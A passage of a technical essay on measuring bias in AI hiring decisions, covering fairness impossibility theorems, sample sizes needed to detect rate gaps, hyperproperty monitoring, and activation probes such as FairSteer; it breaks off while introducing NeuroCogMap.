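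Demographic parity and equalized odds are simple to check once someone has the data. Hardt and colleagues call criteria like these "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and true outcome. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, eight counts describe that distribution, and the invented table of 2,000 letters contains all of them.

However, the counts are not enough to determine why the rates differ. Hardt and colleagues construct two lenders whose scores have exactly the same joint distribution with group and repayment. One lender scores applicants on their group as well as their financial record. The other uses only wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object to the first lender but not the second, yet no oblivious test can tell them apart.

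Activations are a different kind of evidence, so they might distinguish two models in this position, but they would still need some interpretation. Hardt and colleagues point out that seeing the features behind both scores would not be enough without knowing what the features mean or making assumptions about what causes what, and the same is true of a feature in a language model.

### Chouldechova's identity

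The modern debate about these criteria started with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both statements were almost bound to be true together.

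The proof uses four quantities, measured separately in each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that truly has the property.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of people with the property whom the system fails to select.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the system selects.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of selected people who have the property.

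Correct selections make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong selections make up (1 − p) × FPR. Since precision is the share of selections that are correct, the ratio of wrong to correct selections is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

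Suppose another employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In the first group, 50% of applicants are strong, compared with 30% in the second. In both groups, the model misses 20% of strong applicants, and 80% of the people it invites to interview are strong. In the first group, it invites 400 of the 500 strong applicants and 100 of the 500 weak ones, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it invites 240 of the 300 strong applicants and 60 of the 700 weak ones, a false positive rate of 8.6%, so a weak applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from the second.

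The employer can remove this difference only by making the model worse in another respect. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 8.6% with the same precision, the model would have to miss about 66% of that group's strong applicants instead of 20%. If the model instead had false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups, precision in the second group would fall from 80% to 63%.

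Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

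Who is harmed by such a gap depends on the decision, since a false positive gives a weak applicant an interview but can give a defendant a harsher sentence. The identity also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Kusner and colleagues describe a city where police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily, even though the residents break the law no more often. If arrests are used to measure crime, the difference in base rates is partly caused by unequal treatment.

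### The theorem and its two exceptions

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the property, and the same average among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the available information makes perfect prediction possible or the two groups have equal base rates.

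The main step of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let v be the average score of people with the property and u the average for everyone else. Then

(1 − p) × u + p × v = p, which means u = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v).

The other two conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, u must equal both 1 − v and (3/7)(1 − v). This is possible only if v = 1 and u = 0, so everyone with the property gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

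Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee them. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would satisfy all three, but the scores wouldn't distinguish between individuals. More informative scores can still violate some of the conditions. In Hedden's example of coins and rooms, half the coins in each room landed heads and the scores were calibrated, yet the error rates differed between the rooms.

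Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ between two groups, a score that is neither useless nor perfect can satisfy at most one of three conditions: the groups have the same score distribution overall, the same score distribution among people with the same outcome, or the same outcome rate at each score.

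Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How much this matters depends on the size of the differences. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for scores that are calibrated over the whole population:

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = MSE × (P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)).

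Imbalance is the difference in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference in outcomes among people with the same score. MSE is the average squared difference between score and outcome. For two equally large groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, the bracket is about 0.21. With the first employer's rates of 60% and 50%, it is 0.10, so a score with the same MSE would have about half as much total unfairness to split between imbalance and miscalibration.

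More accurate scores also reduce the total. This fits experiments by Bell and colleagues (2023), cited by Elzayn and Goldin, in which systems could satisfy several criteria at the same time if small violations were allowed. But the equation adds up net differences, so the total can be small even when some violations are large, because a bias against group A at one score can cancel a bias in its favour at another.

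### A bias score has to name its criterion

Suppose the employer wants to correct its treatment of group B and leave group A alone. The table shows three corrections, each designed to satisfy a different criterion.

| | All applicants invited | Strong files invited | Weak files invited | Strong share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 45% | 7.5% | 90% |
| Group B at present | 24% | 41.25% | 6.75% | 85.9% |
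| Group B with equalized odds | 26.25% | 45% | 7.5% | 85.7% |
| Group B with predictive parity | 25% | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Group B with demographic parity | 30% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% |

Each correction satisfies its own criterion and fails the other two. A monitor that flagged a model as biased for failing any of the three would flag every version. If the monitor tested only one criterion, its result would depend on which one, and a user who saw only the word "bias" could not tell which criterion the model had failed.

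In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale and Palomba (2026) describe a group of AI agents that examine each response before delivery and revise it if they find a "fairness violation". They report that this worked in all eight configurations they tried. Such a system can look for an insult or a stereotype in one response, but it could not detect a violation of demographic parity from one response.

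Even closely related fairness criteria can move in opposite directions. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to score each step of another model's written reasoning for bias. They trained it on 255,000 steps from answers to questions about social stereotypes, with each step labelled as biased or unbiased by GPT-4o-mini. For each new decision, they sampled 32 chains of reasoning and gave more weight to the votes of chains that scored as fairer.

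The method reduced gaps between groups in predicting reoffending, moderating comments and inferring people's occupations from biographies. With reasoning from a Llama model, it beat a simple majority vote on both equalized odds and equal opportunity, wherever both applied. With reasoning from a Mistral model on the COMPAS data, it reduced the equalized odds gap compared with majority voting but widened the equal opportunity gap. The groups' false positive rates moved closer together by more than their true positive rates moved apart.

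So a score for single pieces of reasoning can help reduce a population-level bias without measuring it. Hall and colleagues could find the mixed result only because they also knew the group and recorded outcome for many cases. The score also did not reliably detect whether a stereotype had influenced the decision. In one pair of examples, a chain of reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but did not base the decision on it scored 0.7443, while one that relied on the stereotype scored 0.7450.

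Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* gives another example of how poorly one fairness score can predict another. It describes tests of whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. Two models with nearly perfect scores on popular fairness benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 on these tests.

The theorems limit which combinations of criteria a system can satisfy, but someone with the right data can still measure bias by each criterion. Chouldechova, for example, checked calibration, predictive parity and both error rates on the same defendants. The theorems also allow a system to satisfy a single criterion. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust an existing predictor to achieve equalized odds, if necessary by using different thresholds for each group and making some decisions at random.

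Matsui Smola and Smola claim more broadly that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair. They prove that if the two groups' data differ in any way, a system can pass every test on the list and still show a difference on some other test. The proof is correct, but it relies on counting any difference as unfairness. In hiring, the difference might be only that one group tends to write longer applications. A specific criterion that matters to applicants is still worth checking, though passing it doesn't justify calling the model fair without qualification.

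Kusner and colleagues think the criteria conflict partly because the goal of prediction is wrong. Sometimes a person's group affects the outcome itself, as when people lose jobs to prejudice and then default on loans. In such cases, they argue, a lender should predict the part of default that the group doesn't cause, rather than default as recorded. The usual conflict then disappears, because that part has the same distribution in every group. But isolating that part requires a causal model that the people affected may well dispute.

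### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

The theorems assume a system with one task and a known population. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that general-purpose language models cannot be made fair across all their uses, even by one nontrivial criterion.

Their most important argument is that such a model has no single population. Demographic parity compares rates within a particular population, such as the applicants for a job. The same model may also draft emails, advise patients and write software, and nobody can say whose rates should be equal across all these uses. They cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair for every possible distribution of data.

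What counts as fair also depends on the use. A lender may need to ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing this information from the model would make it worse at medicine. Each use would need its own similarity measure for individual fairness and causal model for counterfactual fairness.

Hiding the group doesn't work either, because language models can infer it from other details. Deleting those details can damage the text. In one example, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, and the sentence loses its point without her origin.

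Finally, a decision process can be unfair even when each step is fair on its own. Suppose a model and a recruiter each approve half of group A and half of group B, and an applicant needs both approvals. If they approve the same half of group A but opposite halves of group B, half of group A succeeds and nobody from group B does.

These arguments make it unreasonable for a developer to call a general-purpose model fair without saying for what use. They are weaker as a claim about any particular use, because a model that must be unfair to some conceivable population could still be fair to a given employer's applicants. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically, and they leave open how closely a model could satisfy the criteria in practice. They also recommend evaluating models in specific contexts.

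Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, accepts the objection to judging models in general and judges use cases instead. A use case is a model together with a population of prompts from which someone can draw a representative sample. The fairness criterion depends on the use case. If groups should receive a favorable decision at equal rates, as they might in screening applicants, the framework uses demographic parity. Otherwise it compares error rates, focusing on false negatives when a decision helps people and on false positives when it punishes them.

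Bouchard tested text generation with five models and five populations of prompts. The results varied far more between prompt populations for one model than between models. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in nine areas of use and found a similar inconsistency. Reasoning models, for instance, did better in medical decision support but worse in education. Both studies support Anthis and colleagues' view that a general verdict on a model's fairness means little, but they also show that researchers can measure bias in a defined use.

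Résumé screening is the most developed area of this research. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and white candidates for 6,006 real job postings. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests whether a model's choices are valid and whether they meet individual and group standards of fairness. *PopResume* separates differences due to job-relevant qualifications, which the law permits, from differences due to proxies for a person's group.

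So a language model with a narrow job can be tested in the same kinds of ways as any other screening system, but the data is hard to get outside an experiment. Researchers who invent candidates know each one's group and qualifications because they chose them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that the standard fairness toolkits assume a labeled task and a real population of users, and do not create the data for an audit.

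It matters who runs the monitor. A developer that applied one bias probe to all of a model's traffic would face the problem Anthis and colleagues describe, because the same score would have to cover job applications, medical advice and fiction. An employer who monitors letters for one job has a definite population and can choose a criterion before looking at the results. With group labels, the employer could check demographic parity by counting letters. Checking equalized odds would also require finding out how many of the refused applicants could have done the job.

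## Why one response cannot settle a question about rates

Demographic parity is the easiest of the five criteria for the employer to check, but one letter provides almost no evidence about it, as a comparison of two hypothetical models shows.

The even model invites 27% of each group. The uneven model invites 30% of group A and 24% of group B, as in the table of 2,000 letters. The groups are the same size, so both models invite 27% of applicants overall. We assume the two models word their invitations and refusals the same way. An auditor who knows all these rates sees one letter and the applicant's group, and has to guess which model wrote the letter.

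| What the auditor sees | Chance under the even model | Chance under the uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, invited | 13.5% | 15% |
| Group A, refused | 36.5% | 35% |
| Group B, invited | 13.5% | 12% |
| Group B, refused | 36.5% | 38% |

The auditor's best strategy is to guess "uneven" after an invitation to group A or a refusal to group B, and "even" otherwise. This guess is right 53% of the time when the uneven model wrote the letter (15% + 38%) and 50% of the time when the even model did (36.5% + 13.5%). If both models were equally likely to have written it, the auditor is right 51.5% of the time overall, barely better than a coin toss.

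Statisticians measure how far apart two such columns are with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|, with the sum running over the possible observations o.

Each row differs by 0.015, so the total variation distance (TV) is ½ × 4 × 0.015 = 0.03. The best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is again 51.5%. Any detector's false positive rate and miss rate must add up to at least 1 − TV, which is 0.97 here, compared with 1 for flagging letters at random.

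Suppose the auditor accepts a false alarm about the even model 5% of the time. The best detector would flag only invitations to group A. These are 1.11 times as common under the uneven model, so the detector would flag that model 5.6% of the time.

Without the group label, the auditor cannot tell the two models apart, because both produce 27% invitations and 73% refusals, so the distance between them is zero. More letters would not help, because even two million unlabelled decisions would look the same from both models.

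### How many letters it takes

Labelled decisions become informative when the auditor considers them together. The best guess between the two models is right about 63% of the time with 100 decisions, 78% with 500, and 93% with 2,000.

In practice an auditor does not have two known models to choose between, and asks instead whether chance could explain the gap. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal and to require 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. If n applicants from each group apply, the observed difference between the invitation rates has a variance of [p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B))]/n, where p(A) and p(B) are the true rates. The number needed per group is therefore about

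n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B))] / (p(A) − p(B))².

The 1.96 is the false-alarm threshold in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. For rates of 30% and 24%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.1824 = 0.3924 and the squared gap is 0.0036, so n is 7.84 × 0.3924/0.0036, or about 855. A slightly more careful formula, which uses the shared 27% rate to set the threshold, gives about 860.

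A better test would not greatly reduce the number of applicants needed. Even an auditor who knew both models' exact rates in advance, and so had to look for a gap in only one direction, would need about 675 per group.

The employer has 1,000 applicants in each group, which is enough to detect this gap. The difference between 45% and 41.25% among strong applicants is harder to excuse, but it is also harder to detect. The same formula gives about 2,700 strong applicants per group, and the employer has only 600 and 500.

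Choosing the test cases can help an auditor but does not remove the problem. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) proves lower bounds on the number of questions needed by auditors who may choose each one based on earlier answers. The proof also compares two possibilities, a technique known as Le Cam's method. It constructs two random ways of choosing a classifier that lead to different levels of fairness, then shows that too few questions produce nearly the same record under both. However the auditor then estimates fairness, the estimate has more than a one-in-eight chance of missing by more than the chosen tolerance.

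### Requirements on one run, two runs or all of them

Computer scientists met a similar problem in security long before anyone monitored language models. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call the record of one execution a trace and treat a system as the set T of all the traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of its traces is acceptable:

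T ⊆ P.

A single run can break the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file, so a monitor can check runs one at a time. "No letter contains a slur" is a rule of the same kind.

A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of traces. A system satisfies it if its traces, taken all together, form one of those sets:

T ∈ H.

Demographic parity is a requirement about rates, and no rule about single letters could replace it. If we remove every invitation to group B from the even model's letters, the remaining letters badly violate parity. Removing letters could never break a rule that only required each letter to be acceptable, because the remaining letters would still be acceptable.

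Clarkson and Schneider's closest example is a contract that limits a system's mean response time over all executions to one second. A slow execution is acceptable if enough of the others are fast, so nobody can judge it in isolation. A refusal to an applicant from group B is similar, because its effect on the group's rate matters only relative to all the other decisions.

To assess parity, the description of the system has to include the probability of each possible run as well as the list of runs. The even and uneven models could have exactly the same list, because either could invite or refuse any applicant. Clarkson and Schneider's framework allows the description to include these probabilities.

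For some hyperproperties, two runs are enough to prove a violation. Observational determinism, for example, is a security requirement that if two runs look the same at the start to a user without access to secrets, they must continue to look the same.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, describe a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed on a conference website. Two of his papers were officially still pending. The session column showed "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. Neither entry revealed much by itself, but the accepted papers in the list also showed "not yet assigned" and the rejected ones were blank, so comparing the rows revealed both decisions before the announcement.

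In the employer's case, a rule that compares two runs might require the same decision for two files that differ only in the applicant's group. If the model always gave the same answer to the same file, one mismatch would prove that the group mattered. But it proves little when the model samples its words, because two applicants who each have a 45% chance of an invitation receive different decisions 49.5% of the time.

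For the same reason, no finite number of letters can refute demographic parity with certainty. The even model would produce a gap of six points or more, in either direction, in about one of every 400 hiring rounds with 1,000 applicants per group. An auditor can therefore reject parity only with a stated risk of error.

For some other rules, a monitor can never reach a useful verdict, even when chance plays no part. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) considers rules of the form "for every run, there is another run that matches it in some way". An employer might require that for every refused applicant from group B, the model also refuses an equally strong applicant from group A. A monitor could never report a violation, because a matching refusal might still come. It could never report compliance either, because the next refusal might have no match.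 Stucki and colleagues prove that a large class of such rules cannot be monitored from observed runs alone, but that some of them can be checked if the monitor also has information about what the system can do.

Many rules that cannot be monitored over an open-ended series of runs can be monitored when the number of runs has a known maximum (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019, *Monitoring Hyperproperties*). For example, when a hiring round closes after 2,000 applications, the employer can determine whether each refusal in that round had a match, but not whether the same will hold in the next round.

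Monitoring a hyperproperty often means storing earlier runs for comparison. To check demographic parity, a monitor needs to store only four counts, the invitations and refusals in each group. But a strictly response-level monitor cannot keep even these counts, because it stores nothing between responses.

### Runs that the monitor makes for itself

A monitor can construct the traces it needs instead of waiting for a system to produce them. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) distinguish traces that a system produces in normal use from traces that the monitor constructs using a function they call a generator.

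One of the paper's experiments simulated a robot moving across a 10-by-10 grid to a secret target. An observer could see only which areas of the grid the robot passed through. The rule was that two runs with the same public instructions should look the same to the observer, so that nothing about the target leaked. A monitor that relied only on observed runs had to wait until two with the same instructions happened to look different. This could take hundreds of runs, and when the instructions listed more than nine areas, the monitor found no violation within the limit of 2,048 runs. When a generator sampled more runs with the same instructions, the monitor typically found the violation after observing one or two runs.

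Constructed runs can also correct false alarms. Another experiment tested 30 programs against a rule that required a certain matching run to be possible. A monitor limited to observed runs reported violations in several programs where the matching run was possible but had not yet occurred. A monitor that searched for the matching run found it.

An older security technique, secure multi-execution, runs a program a second time with default values in place of the secret inputs and compares the public outputs. Treating the applicant's group as the secret turns this into a test of the model's disposition. The test re-runs one application with the group signal changed and compares the responses.

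Such a test can provide evidence about how the group affects one applicant's chances, but it does not measure either group's invitation rate. The employer could invent 1,000 applicants for each group instead of waiting for real ones, but the resulting rates would describe the invented applicants. Chalupa and colleagues prove that constructed runs can replace observed ones only under certain conditions. For example, if a rule requires a matching run to exist, the constructed match must be one that the real system could produce. The corresponding condition for hiring is that the invented files resemble the real ones in everything that affects the model's decisions, which is difficult to verify.

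### A decision and the probability behind it

Activations can make each run more informative, because they may reveal how likely the decision was. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, provide a useful way to describe the difference. They model a system's decisions as a series of coin tosses. Toss number i has an outcome x(i), which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the coin has a bias p(i), which here means only its chance of landing heads. They define two averages over the first t tosses:

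outcome fairness = (x(1) + … + x(t))/t

bias fairness = (p(1) + … + p(t))/t.

If heads is an invitation, the first average is the share of a group's letters that are invitations. The second is the group's average probability of an invitation, which a monitor could calculate if it could read the probability of "invite" at the deciding word, while the decision was still open. The second average is closer to what the employer wants to know, because demographic parity, as Cano and colleagues define it, compares the groups' probabilities of acceptance. None of the monitors in their paper reads these probabilities. They all use the outcomes, and one also uses a record of which coin produced each outcome.

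Both averages estimate the same invitation rate, but the average of the probabilities is less noisy, because it leaves out the luck of each draw. The law of total variance separates the two sources of noise:

Var(x) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term on the right measures how much the chance of an invitation varies between applicants. The second measures the variation due to luck in whether an applicant with a given chance is invited or refused.

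Suppose every strong file in group A has exactly a 45% chance and every weak file exactly 7.5%. The variance of 0.21 then consists of 0.034 from differences between applicants and 0.176 from luck. In group B, with chances of 41.25% and 6.75%, the 0.182 consists of 0.030 and 0.153. Luck accounts for about five-sixths of the total. A monitor that read every probability exactly would need only

7.84 × (0.0338 + 0.0298)/0.0036 ≈ 138

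applicants per group, so about 140 instead of 860.

This saving depends on how much the chances vary between applicants, and the calculation assumes a standard deviation of about 0.18. If every member of a group had the same chance, one exact reading from each group would reveal the gap. If nearly every chance were close to 0 or 1, the probabilities would give little more information than the letters, and the employer would again need about 860.

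*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same method for scoring language models on tests. When a model answers with a single token, the tester should record the probability of the correct token rather than sample an answer and grade it. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds. Sampling two answers per question and averaging the results cuts the variance by one-third, and sampling four cuts it by half.

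The employer could use repeated runs too. With ten runs per file, about 210 applicants per group would be enough, but the model would have to write 2,100 letters for each group. A provider that records the probability of the deciding word can avoid the repeated runs. If the model decides in one word, the provider doesn't need a probe, because the model already computes that probability.

The advantage disappears if the software always picks the most likely token, a setting known as temperature zero. Every invitation then has a probability of 0 or 1, so the probability gives no information beyond what is already in the letter.

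Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. In the example with evenly spread chances, doing so removes the random variation in answers to each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the result. In the employer's table, every applicant has less than an even chance of an invitation. If one word determined the decision, the same model at temperature zero would refuse all 2,000 applicants, and the gap between the groups would disappear.

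### When the model reasons first

Miller's shortcut does not work for models that reason at length before they answer, because most of the randomness may then come from the reasoning. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) studied how the likely answer changes as a model writes. In GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a single token partway through a response could change the final answer, and the model's high confidence in that answer hid much of this uncertainty. According to *Forking Fast* (2026), the distribution of possible answers typically stays the same or drifts slowly for long stretches, then changes suddenly, sometimes after one token.

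The timing of a monitor's reading therefore matters. Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of an invitation before the model writes its first word. After ten sentences of reasoning, the chance might be 80% in one run and 10% in another. It would still average 45% across many runs, so reading late does not distort the estimate of the group's rate. But later readings vary more by chance from run to run. To get the full saving, the monitor needs the probability at the start, before the response contains any text that could reveal it.

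In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes can estimate such probabilities. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models, on six tests of behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the test, 23% to 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. Small differences in wording could matter. For one prompt, the model's chance of complying was 70% after the opening "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after "Alright, so I need to".

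To measure these chances, they cut responses off after each sentence and had the model finish each partial response ten times. This takes too much computation for routine monitoring, so they also trained linear probes to predict the chances from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the more likely behaviour 64% to 91% of the time. Their probability estimates were off on average by about 0.1 to 0.2 in the tests with free-form answers and about 0.2 to 0.3 in the multiple-choice tests. Probes trained only on the final answers did worse, so a probe that detects refusals in finished text may not predict them well.

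These errors are much larger than the employer's gap of 0.06. Part of the measured error comes from the labels, because estimating a 50% chance from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.16. Random errors also average out over many applicants. If a probe's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 and were unrelated to the applicant's group or true chance, the employer would need about 310 applicants per group, still far fewer than 860.

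Errors that differ between groups are more serious. A probe that overestimated group B's chances by 0.06 but was accurate for group A would hide the gap completely, even with more applicants.

A probe may also predict a decision without reading anything the model uses to make it. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses this problem for signals about options that a model could still take. A decoder may find such a signal because the model computed the consequences of each option, or because the decoder itself learned to reconstruct those consequences from other information. Similarly, a probe for invitations could learn to recognise strong files and assign all of them a 43% chance. Its predictions would be fairly accurate on average, but they would be the same for strong applicants in group A and group B.

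### Who else applied, who could do the job and what happens next

A perfect probe would still leave some questions open, because the same model can satisfy parity with one set of applicants and violate it with another. This is true even though the even and uneven models have different weights, so an expert who had studied both could perhaps tell them apart from the activations of one run.

Suppose a model ignores the applicant's group and gives every strong file a 45% chance of an invitation and every weak file a 7.5% chance. At one employer, 52% of the applicants in each group are strong, so the model invites 27% of each group. At another employer, 60% of group A and 44% of group B are strong, so it invites 30% of group A and 24% of group B. A given file produces the same activations at both employers.

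Even if a monitor could read the applicant's group, the strength of the file and the exact chance of an invitation, it could identify only which of four kinds of applicant had applied. Strong applicants from group A, for instance, make up 26% of all applicants at the first employer and 30% at the second. The total variation distance between the two sets of applicants is 0.08, so the best guess about which employer a file came from would be right 54% of the time. Better probes could not raise this accuracy, because the missing information is about the other applicants.

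Activations also cannot contain information about the true outcome beyond what the file predicts. In the notation of Cano and colleagues, a classifier receives a person's group and other features, but not the true outcome. Suppose 100 of group B's weak-looking files belong to people who could do the job. Group B then has 600 qualified applicants instead of 500, and the model invites 206.25 + 6.75 = 213 of them on average. The invitation rate among group B's qualified applicants falls from 41.25% to 35.5%, although no activation in any run has changed.

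Passing an audit also does not guarantee that future decisions will be fair. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company that passes an audit of its classifier on a limited set of cases and then deploys a different classifier, which must give the same answers on those cases but can behave differently on all others. This is a worst case, because the company can choose any classifier that fits the audit. An honest employer can have the same problem by accident, for instance if an update changes how the model treats files that no auditor tested.

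Cano and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the future, no monitor can establish a long-run rate. They consider a monitor that watches the tosses and, after each one, gives an interval that should contain the share of heads in the limit, with some chosen probability of being right. The proof uses only coins that always land heads or always land tails:

1. In one possible world, every coin always lands tails, so the long-run share of heads is 0.
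2. In another, the first k coins always land tails and every later coin always lands heads, so the long-run share is 1.
3. After k tosses, the monitor has seen k tails in either world. Its interval has to contain both 0 and 1 to be right in both.
4. This is true for every k, so the monitor can never rule anything out, however many tails it sees.

The only safe answer is "between 0% and 100%". Allowing a small probability of error does not help, because nothing in either world is random. Reading activations does not help either, because even a monitor that could read the exact bias of every coin tossed so far would get k zeros in both worlds.

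The result depends on allowing the coin to change in any way in the future. If the coin never changes, Cano and colleagues show that the observed share of heads after 1,000 tosses is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% probability. Monitors that keep a running estimate rely on the assumption that the coins never change, or on a weaker assumption about how they change.

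A wrong assumption can make a monitor confident in a wrong estimate. In one example, a system has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. It starts with the first and rarely switches between them. In the long run, half of the tosses are heads. A monitor that assumed a single fixed coin would see mostly heads for a long time and report, with high confidence, that the long-run rate was far from one half.

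## Probes trained to flag biased responses

Several research groups have trained probes to flag biased answers, and some report almost perfect accuracy. A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, so what it detects depends on how the researchers chose the labels. These probes learned to detect something other than invitation rates, so their accuracy is consistent with the result that one letter provides almost no evidence about those rates.

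### A detector trained on stereotype questions

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tries to detect a biased answer just before a model gives it, and then corrects the model's activations. They tested it on six open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Most of the labels come from BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one of the paper's examples, a man and a woman delay a meeting by arriving late, and the model must choose whether the secretary was the woman, the man or "unknown". The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so "unknown" is correct. A response counts as biased if the model picks the stereotyped answer, here the woman, and as unbiased if it picks the neutral one. Li and colleagues also mixed in 10,266 general-knowledge questions from another benchmark,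 MMLU, so that the probe would not rely on quirks of BBQ.

For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They fitted a linear probe at every layer, using four-fifths of the examples for training and the rest for validation. Validation accuracy peaked above 90% in the middle layers and was still above 87% in the last layer of every model. The finished system reads one layer per model, between layers 13 and 15.

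To build the correction, they took 110 BBQ questions and made two versions of each, one ending with the neutral answer and the other with the stereotyped answer. The correction v is the average difference between the activations for the two versions, neutral minus stereotyped. When the model runs, the probe estimates the probability that the coming answer will be unbiased. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system replaces the activation a with

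a + v,

and the remaining layers continue from there. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The label identifies individual responses that draw a conclusion about a person that the text doesn't support, which a monitor of single responses can reasonably look for. BBQ's bias score measures whether a model leans towards stereotypes overall, which the label doesn't capture. For questions without enough information, the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype.

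Suppose a careless model and a prejudiced model each answer 1,000 such questions. The careless model answers "unknown" 600 times and otherwise guesses, giving 200 stereotyped answers and 200 that go against the stereotype, so its bias score is zero. The prejudiced model answers "unknown" 800 times and gives the stereotyped answer the other 200 times, so its score is 20%. A detector that flagged every stereotyped answer and nothing else would flag 200 answers from each model.

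Most of the evidence for the system concerns the corrected answers. On BBQ, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 71% to 90%, and its bias score on questions without enough information to answer fell from 13.6% to 1.5%. About half of BBQ's questions do contain enough information, so the system can't have reached 90% by pushing every answer towards "unknown". However, this test used the whole benchmark, including questions the detector was trained on.

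Li and colleagues tried three other benchmarks. The largest gains came on UNQOVER, which asks similar questions. Accuracy rose for all six models, including from 21% to 58% for Llama 3 8B. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matched alternative, so 50% would mean no preference. That rate fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points and remained around 67% to 71%. In the last test, the models continued texts about social groups, and GPT-4 rated the results for stereotyping from 0 to 100. The ratings fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

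The system transfers to some extent, and best to questions like those it was trained on. These scores don't measure how often the detector was right on the new tasks, because adding v might improve answers even when the detector triggers it at the wrong times. None of the tasks resembles the employer's letters, because a refusal to one applicant is not a stereotyped answer and there is no "unknown" option to compare it with.

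### Near-perfect scores on finished answers

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores. NeuroCogMap groups sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar texts, which gives 270 clusters in the smallest model. To detect bias, it summarises each answer in 12 numbers derived from these clusters and trains a classifier on them.

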